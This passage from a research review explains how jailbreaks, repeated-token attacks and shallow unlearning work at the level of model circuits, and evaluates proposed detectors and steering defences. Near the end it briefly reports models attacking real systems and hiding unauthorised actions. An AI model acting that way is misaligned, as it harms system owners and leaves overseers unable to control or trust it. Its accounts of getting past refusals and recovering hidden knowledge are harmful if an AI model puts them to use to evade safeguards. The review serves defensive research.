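The other tokens receive about 96% of the attention with 10 copies, 21% with 1,000, and 3% with 10,000. As the number of copies grows, the output approaches $v$, which is what the head would produce if the word were the first token in the text. Information about position doesn't prevent this, because these models use it to adjust the attention scores, not the vectors that the head averages. Yona and colleagues prove a more general version for a whole transformer.

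The neurons then respond to the repeated words as if each one began a new text, and later heads give them far too much attention. Creating a sink took from about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1 to about 4,000 in Llama 3. Some words in LLaMA-2 never created one, which suggests that other factors also matter. The first layer's method of detecting the first token appeared specific to LLaMA-2, although all four models had neurons that amplified the signal.

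The link to memorised text is less clear. In one example from Yona and colleagues, a repeated word led Pythia-12B to write about 3D printing in terms similar to a page in its training data. The output paraphrases a common explanation, so it is weak evidence that the model had memorised that page. The researchers say they don't know how the false sinks lead a model to reveal training data.

The attention sink is learned and useful, but its response to long repetition is probably an accident. This response comes from how attention averages information and doesn't depend on overlap between unrelated features. In this respect, it resembles the one-layer model's "keep in bay" mistake.

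Anyone who can send text to the model can trigger this failure. A provider could block long repetitions, but Yona and colleagues found that other inputs can activate the same neurons without repeating any word exactly. They therefore changed the circuit itself by recording a sink neuron's activity at the second token, where it is normally low, and using that value at every later position, so that only the first token can become a sink.

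Yona and colleagues tested the fix on three of the models with five standard benchmarks. Scores changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points, which the researchers consider negligible, although Mistral's scores fell slightly on all five. The fix stops the neurons from amplifying the false signal, but the researchers acknowledge that the first attention layer still can't reliably distinguish a long repetition from a single token.

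### Knowledge hidden behind a gate

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning, instead of teaching the model to refuse questions about it. If unlearning worked completely, a jailbreak would have nothing to extract. Developers often check the result with multiple-choice questions, but a low score can mislead. In the experiment with harmful statements, Claude got about half of the questions wrong while usually still representing the right answer.

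Shone and Dunlap examined open models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). They compared the neurons in these models with those in the original versions to see how each unlearning method had lowered the models' scores on tests of this knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

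Their test used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, some of the models scored close to 25%, about the same as guessing, when they had to choose one of four letters. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

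This second test can detect knowledge that the first one misses. Suppose a model originally gives the right answer a logit of 5 and each of the three wrong answers a logit of 3. If unlearning lowers all four by 10, the model becomes very unlikely to write any of them, but it still ranks the right answer first. But ranking the right answer first is easier than producing it without help, so the result doesn't show that these models could still use all of their former knowledge. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it in a form that neither test detects.

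凤凰网 describes two ways unlearning hid the answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers a change that disrupts the rest of the computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that a model gives only when a certain trigger appears. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. In other models, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers, and the later layers suppress it. This happened with four methods, including gradient ascent, which trains a model to make unwanted text less likely.

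Earlier research had found a similar gate in models trained with RMU, an unlearning method from 2024. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* reports that the method works mainly by flooding the residual stream with "junk" when the subject is hazardous, which makes the model incoherent. The method removed some of the hazardous knowledge, but a significant part remained.

In each case, the model learns a new mechanism that acts on its older circuits for recalling facts, although developers wanted a different result. If training rewards a model only for giving fewer right answers, the model can meet that goal either by erasing the knowledge or by blocking its effect on the output, and the reward doesn't particularly favour erasure.

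*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a related argument using information theory. Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $H$ the model's internal representation and $Y$ its output. Write $I(S;H)$ for the amount of information about the fact in the representation, and $I(S;Y)$ for the amount in the output. Since the model computes its output from the representation,

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;H)$$

If a question has four equally likely answers, the correct answer carries 2 bits of information. A model that answers at random reveals neither bit, but its representation could still contain both. The paper shows that suppressing the output leaves the information in the representation if the earlier layers that build it don't change.

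A gate can still be useful because it blocks ordinary questions. How well it resists an outsider depends partly on whether unusual questions also trigger it. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which Microsoft researchers found that models could pass standard forgetting tests but behave differently when questions were changed or prompts were strategic. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports a maximum recovery rate of 84.3%, which suggests that someone who can only send prompts may sometimes get past the gate. Anyone with access to a model's weights has more options, so hiding knowledge offers less protection in an open model.

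Removing knowledge completely is difficult because many facts share the same parts of a model. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps produce "John" in answers about both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. Disabling it to remove the first fact could damage the second. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 凤凰网 reports that the number was between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts they tested.

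Successfully removing a fact could also cause a model to give a plausible wrong answer. When the researchers disabled neurons that helped a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. They suggest that some hallucinations may arise when a model lacks a fact and the remaining clues point to a plausible substitute. The known-entity circuit in Claude could make this more likely, because a famous title might still suppress the "can't answer" features after the model can no longer recall who wrote the book. A developer who wants a model to decline to answer after a fact is removed may therefore also have to change how the model recognises the subject.

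## Whether circuit analysis can predict or prevent attacks

Researchers traced most of the circuits described so far only after a model had failed. To help defend a model, circuit analysis would also have to predict which attacks will work, detect an attack in progress, or suggest a repair. Researchers have used it to make a few correct predictions, such as the weight-sparse transformer's mistakes on long lists and Claude's refusal of a harmless question containing a word whose letters were spaced out. Each prediction concerned a single behaviour that the researchers had already studied closely. Attempts to predict, detect or prevent jailbreaks more generally are recent and small, and the claims in some of the papers' abstracts go beyond the experimental results.

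### Do successful attacks reroute a model's computation?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attack's success is related to how much it changes a model's attribution graph. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts for Llama-2-7B-chat, each with a harmless request and an attack. They built a graph for each prompt and matched similar features between the two graphs in each pair. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded.

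The researchers compared the graphs in four ways. They measured the share of features without a match, counted the features that the attack weakened, and counted the features that appeared only under attack. The fourth measure, path rerouting, follows the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph. For each path $p$, it is

$$R(p) = \frac{|A(p;\tilde{x}) - A(p;x)|}{A(p;x)}$$

where $x$ is the harmless prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is the attack, and $A$ is the product of the connection weights along the path. A path that disappears scores 1, and one that becomes three times as strong scores 2.

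| Measure | Correlation with success | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| features without a match | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | 0.264 |
| weakened features | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | 0.503 |
| new features | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 | 0.389 |
| path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.010 |

Only path rerouting has a low p-value, 0.010. With four tests, the chance that at least one would reach that level by luck is about 4%, so the result is barely significant after correcting for multiple tests. The intervals for unmatched and weakened features also exclude zero, although Wagle and colleagues write that only the interval for path rerouting does. Those two intervals conflict with their p-values, which suggests that the intervals are unreliable with so few successes.

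With only four successes, one or two wrong labels could change the result. The researchers describe two of the successful replies in detail. Both begin with words that could easily open a refusal, such as "As a responsible and ethical AI language", but the researchers say both go on to give technical content.

The correlation came almost entirely from attacks that lead the model from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. Among 11 such attacks, the four successes scored 0.88 or more and the seven failures scored 0.67 or less. A random ordering would put the four successes on top once in 330 times. But the researchers chose this group after seeing the results, and they added one of the successes to it from another category.

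They then ran 500 more pairs, in which the harmless prompt and the attack were about unrelated topics. Path rerouting was exactly zero for every pair, including the 42 in which the attack succeeded, because the two graphs had almost no matching features and so no shared paths to compare. The larger test therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the first result.

Even a reliable correlation would be hard to use, because someone defending a model usually sees only the attack and has no harmless prompt on a related topic to compare it with. The name "path rerouting" also overstates what the measure detects. The measure follows only paths from the harmless prompt's graph, so it can detect changes in those paths but not whether the computation moved to new ones.

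Wagle and colleagues say in their abstract that targeted interventions made models more robust and that their experiments covered several models. In the paper, they report results for only one model, and all four of their interventions failed. For each successful attack, they set the three most active new features to zero, and the model still didn't refuse. They attribute this to redundancy, since those three features made up only about 15% of the new activity. They may also have picked the wrong target, because the number of new features had no clear relationship with attack success. The paths did, but they didn't try changing those. Their graphs covered at most the first ten of the model's 32 layers, so any refusal features in later layers would be left out.

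### Removing a jailbreak circuit to expose a refusal

Another approach is to find the circuit an attack uses and run the model without it. If the model then refuses a request it would otherwise answer, the request is probably a jailbreak. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the same Llama model, using harmful requests followed by text optimised to make the model comply.

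They learned a mask over the model's 1.6 million connections and kept the 5% that best reproduced the agreeable opening, or about 80,000 connections. They removed this circuit while the model wrote its first token, then restored it for the rest of the reply. As a baseline, they replaced the first token with a random one. The table shows how often the model refused:

| Change to the first token | Requests about hacking and theft | Varied harmful requests |
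|---|---|---|
| random token | 28% | 30% |
| circuit found using one token of the answer | 36% | 54% |
| circuit found using three tokens of the answer | 48% | 80% |

According to the abstract, removing the circuit reduces attack success by up to 80%, but a random token produces a refusal in 30% of those cases, so the gain over a random token is 50 percentage points on the varied requests. On the others, the gain is 20 points, which is only ten more refusals in a test set of 50 prompts.

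The baseline shows how much this attack depends on the first word, since disturbing that word in any way brings back some refusals. Kwon's experiments with supplied openings would lead us to expect this. The circuit may be the one that starts any agreeable reply, in which case removing it could also make the model refuse harmless requests. Mehrbod and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They note that without the circuit the model often began with repeated tokens and almost always collapsed to the same output, which suggests general damage. Removing an equal number of random connections would have been a better control than a random token.

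### Safety features that an attack has silenced

An attribution graph leaves out inactive features, so it can't show that an attack worked by keeping a safety feature inactive. On any prompt, about 99% of a transcoder's features are inactive, mostly because they have nothing to do with the prompt. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) look for inactive features that the prompt pushes towards activation but that other active features suppress.

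They begin with features that are more active on harmful requests the model refuses than on harmless ones. In Qwen3-8B, this narrowed 35,831 features to 50 candidates in under a minute. They then remove each candidate on up to 100 refused prompts, which takes about twelve minutes per feature, or ten hours for all 50. Finally, they give each feature a score called its counterfactual activation potential:

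$$\mathrm{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f)\cdot z_\gamma(f)\cdot \mathrm{SC}(f)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how strongly the refused prompts push the feature towards activation, and $\gamma$ is how strongly other active features suppress it. The $z$ means each is measured in standard deviations above or below the average. $\mathrm{SC}$ is the share of refused prompts that the model answers once the feature is removed.

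The score is the product of three parts and is meant to be high only when all three are high, but two negative parts also give a positive product. One feature in Gemma-3-4B has $z_\alpha = -0.72$, $z_\gamma = -0.68$ and $\mathrm{SC} = 0.72$. Refused prompts push it less than average and other features suppress it less than average, yet its score of 0.35 is the highest among the ten Gemma-3-4B features that Swain and Dutta followed through a jailbreak.

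The experiments are more convincing than the score. Removing a single feature made a model comply with up to 82.5% of the prompts tested. Across five models, 78% to 100% of the candidate features caused at least one such change, although one change in up to 100 prompts is a lenient standard. Two of the five are base models. One of them, Gemma-2-2B, "refuses" mainly by deflecting or echoing the prompt, so some of these changes may have little to do with refusal in a chat model.

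Swain and Dutta tested a real attack by using another model to rewrite refused requests until the requests succeeded. They tracked ten features in each of three chat models. Activity fell in 20 of the 30 features, and suppression rose in 19 of those 20. In the most extreme case, suppression quadrupled and activity fell by 80%.

They also increased the activity of the suppressing features directly, without changing the prompt. An eightfold increase lowered the target feature's activity by 42% on average and made the models comply with 29% of the requests they had refused. With the same increase in random features from the same layers, the models complied with 5%. This is good evidence that suppression can cause a model to comply, but the suppressing features also affect many other parts of the model, so the drop in the target feature's activity may not explain all of the effect.

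Results were also less consistent in Gemma-2-2B, where suppression rose for all ten features tested, but only three became less active on the prompt and some became much more active. Rising suppression alone is therefore poor evidence that an attack has silenced a feature.

It is also unclear whether this interaction was learned in training or is accidental, and the steering experiment can't distinguish the two. The suppression term adds up negative connections calculated from the transcoder's fixed weights, which could include accidental interference weights as well as inhibition learned in training. An attack that activates storytelling features might use a learned connection, such as one that helps the model write about crime in fiction, or an accidental one.

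### What a monitor would cost in false alarms

Swain and Dutta also trained a simple classifier on the three parts of the score to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses.

| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
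|---|---|---|
| refusal direction | 0.546 | 0.453 |
| activity of all active features | 0.668 | 0.421 |
| parts of the CAP score | 0.788 | 0.719 |

The new classifier did better than the others, reaching 0.940 in Qwen3-1.7B. However, the harmful prompts in this test were ones the models had refused. A monitor is most useful when the model fails to refuse, and these figures don't show how well the classifier would work in those cases.

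For Gemma-2-2B, the classifier's reported balanced accuracy is 0.738, which is the average of its accuracy on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. If the two are equal, it would wrongly flag about 26% of harmless prompts. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the classifier would flag about 262 of every 1,000 requests, and at most one of those would be harmful. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. The test prompts were harder than everyday requests, so the false alarm rate in practice could be lower, but it would have to be far lower before a developer could use the classifier to block requests.

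### Why restoring one feature seldom restores refusal

Swain and Dutta tested whether turning safety features back on in Gemma-2-2B would restore refusal after an attack had suppressed them. They returned one feature at a time to its level on the original, refused prompt, and the model refused in only 27 of 182 cases. Restoring the feature whose removal had caused the most compliance brought back refusal in 10% of cases, compared with 30% for the feature whose removal had caused the least. A feature can therefore be necessary for refusal without being enough to produce it.

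A small example shows how removing one feature can break refusal when restoring one doesn't repair it. Suppose ten features each add 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses if the total is at least 9.5. Removing any one feature lowers the total to 9, so the model complies. Now suppose an attack halves the activity of five features, which lowers the total to 7.5. Restoring one of them raises it only to 8. In general, the number of features $k$ that a defender must restore is

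$$k \ge \frac{\theta - T}{g}$$

where $\theta$ is the total needed for refusal, $T$ is the total during the attack, and $g$ is what each restored feature adds. Here, $k$ is $(9.5 - 7.5)/0.5$, or four of the five weakened features.

Redundancy can also make attacks harder to prevent. Spare and dormant refusal features protect a model from someone who removes its parts, but the features that support compliance can be redundant too, so an attack can still work after a defender removes a few of them. This may be why turning off three features had no effect in the experiments by Wagle and colleagues.

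A defender could also push a single feature well above its normal level. In the example, raising one weakened feature from 0.5 to 2.5 would supply the missing 2 points. But if the defender adds the same 2 points on every request, a harmless request with a refusal signal of 8 would reach 10, and the model would refuse it. A repair to one feature therefore tends to be either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to affect ordinary use. The defender could avoid this by acting on many features, or by acting only after something else has detected an attack.

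### Different training, different refusal circuits

A repair that works on one model may also fail on another, because the circuit for refusal depends on how developers trained the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in three ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies. The second used examples that also explain why a request is safe or harmful. The third, ORPO, teaches the model to prefer one reply over another.

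The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that drew a harmful answer, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that each model refused:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks succeeded | Llama: harmless refused | Gemma-2-9B: attacks succeeded | Gemma: harmless refused | Qwen3-8B: attacks succeeded | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
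| ordinary fine-tuning | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| reasoning version | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO stopped the most attacks in every model but also made the models refuse about a third of the harmless requests. The reasoning version of Gemma refused almost no harmless requests, though more than a third of attacks still worked on it.

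The methods also produced different circuits. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from the reasoning version. In Llama, an attention head that opposed refusal had the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning. After reasoning training, a late MLP layer that supported refusal had the largest effect. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP layers. In Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO spread support for refusal fairly evenly over the tested components, while reasoning training concentrated the largest effects in two late MLP layers, one of which opposed refusal.

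Ordinary fine-tuning left Llama and Gemma especially vulnerable to role-play and to attacks that ask the model to begin its reply agreeably, and the other two methods largely fixed this. The Qwen models resisted such attacks but remained vulnerable to encoded text. The researchers think that a circuit concentrated in attention heads may react too much to particular words, so rewording a request would make it easier to avoid.

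This explanation is plausible but untested. Training shaped both the circuits and the weaknesses, so they could be correlated without one causing the other. To test it, researchers would need to change the circuit without retraining the model and see whether the model's weaknesses change as expected. The comparison between methods is also imperfectly controlled, because ORPO needs a preferred and a rejected reply for each prompt and therefore used a different set of training prompts.

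In the study, attribution patching sometimes gave the wrong sign for an MLP layer's effect in Gemma and Qwen, so that a layer that supported refusal appeared to oppose it, or the reverse. Developers who used this fast method to audit many models would still have to confirm its results with slower experiments.

### Steering as a defence

The side effects of steering a model towards refusal vary widely. Adding a harm direction to Sarvam-30B caused few refusals of harmless requests, while counteracting a role-play scenario in Gemma caused a great many.

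Nguyen and colleagues also measured how steering affects general knowledge, using 200 multiple-choice questions. The Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning answered 35.5% correctly without steering, 16.5% with moderate steering and 0% with strong steering. The ORPO model's score also fell to zero, from 28.5%. Guessing among four options should give about 25%, so the steered models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Gemma's scores hardly changed. Safety and general ability seem easier to separate in some models than in others, so developers would have to check each model.

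Steering single components failed in several ways. One Llama model repeated a single token, one Gemma model became no safer, and another lost some of its general ability. A redundant refusal circuit would explain why the one Gemma model became no safer.

Choosing more carefully which features to steer may help. Swain and Dutta describe a method from Assogba and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) that steers features chosen by comparing harmful prompts with jailbreaks. In preliminary results from May 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether steering it will change the model's behaviour. If this holds, developers could use circuit analysis to rule out features that look relevant but have little influence, even if nobody can trace a whole refusal circuit.

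Training methods such as HARC's can change many features at once, which avoids some of the limits of steering.

### Whether whole circuits are worth tracing

Two leading interpretability teams have decided to spend less effort on explaining whole models. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now looks for problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and that its members are especially suited to solve. It measures progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger goal and which researchers can test now. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also emphasised testing ideas on today's models.

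Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break models into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

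Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal fewer problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did, and they can't wait for a complete account of its circuits.

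Jailbreak research gives this change some support. HARC, which used only two directions and no circuit map, has better evidence of stopping attacks than any circuit-based defence described here. The circuit-based detectors have not been shown to find new attacks without flagging many ordinary requests.

One argument for tracing circuits is that it might reveal problems nobody has thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that reverse-engineering models would explain known safety problems, uncover new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models, as testingthewaters (2026) recounts in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. A proxy task can't easily find unforeseen problems, because researchers have to know what they are looking for to design it.

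A proxy can also be wrong without anyone noticing. For example, the standard test of unlearning failed to detect knowledge that some models still had. Comparing the models' neurons showed how training had hidden that knowledge. This analysis was limited and aimed at a practical question, so it also fits the pragmatic approach, but it depended on methods for studying mechanisms.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern models can be understood without a sparse autoencoder. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained. If he is right, researchers could trace circuits in the model itself and avoid the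 errors that a transcoder introduces. His findings would also weaken the case that interference between unrelated features is a major cause of attacks.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. His percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts. This matters for security because the attacks on toy networks combined many small effects, which a description based on strong activations could miss. Understandable neurons would make circuits easier to trace, but researchers would still need to test the security benefit directly by checking whether circuits are better than a simple detector with the same false-alarm rate at predicting which new attacks will work.
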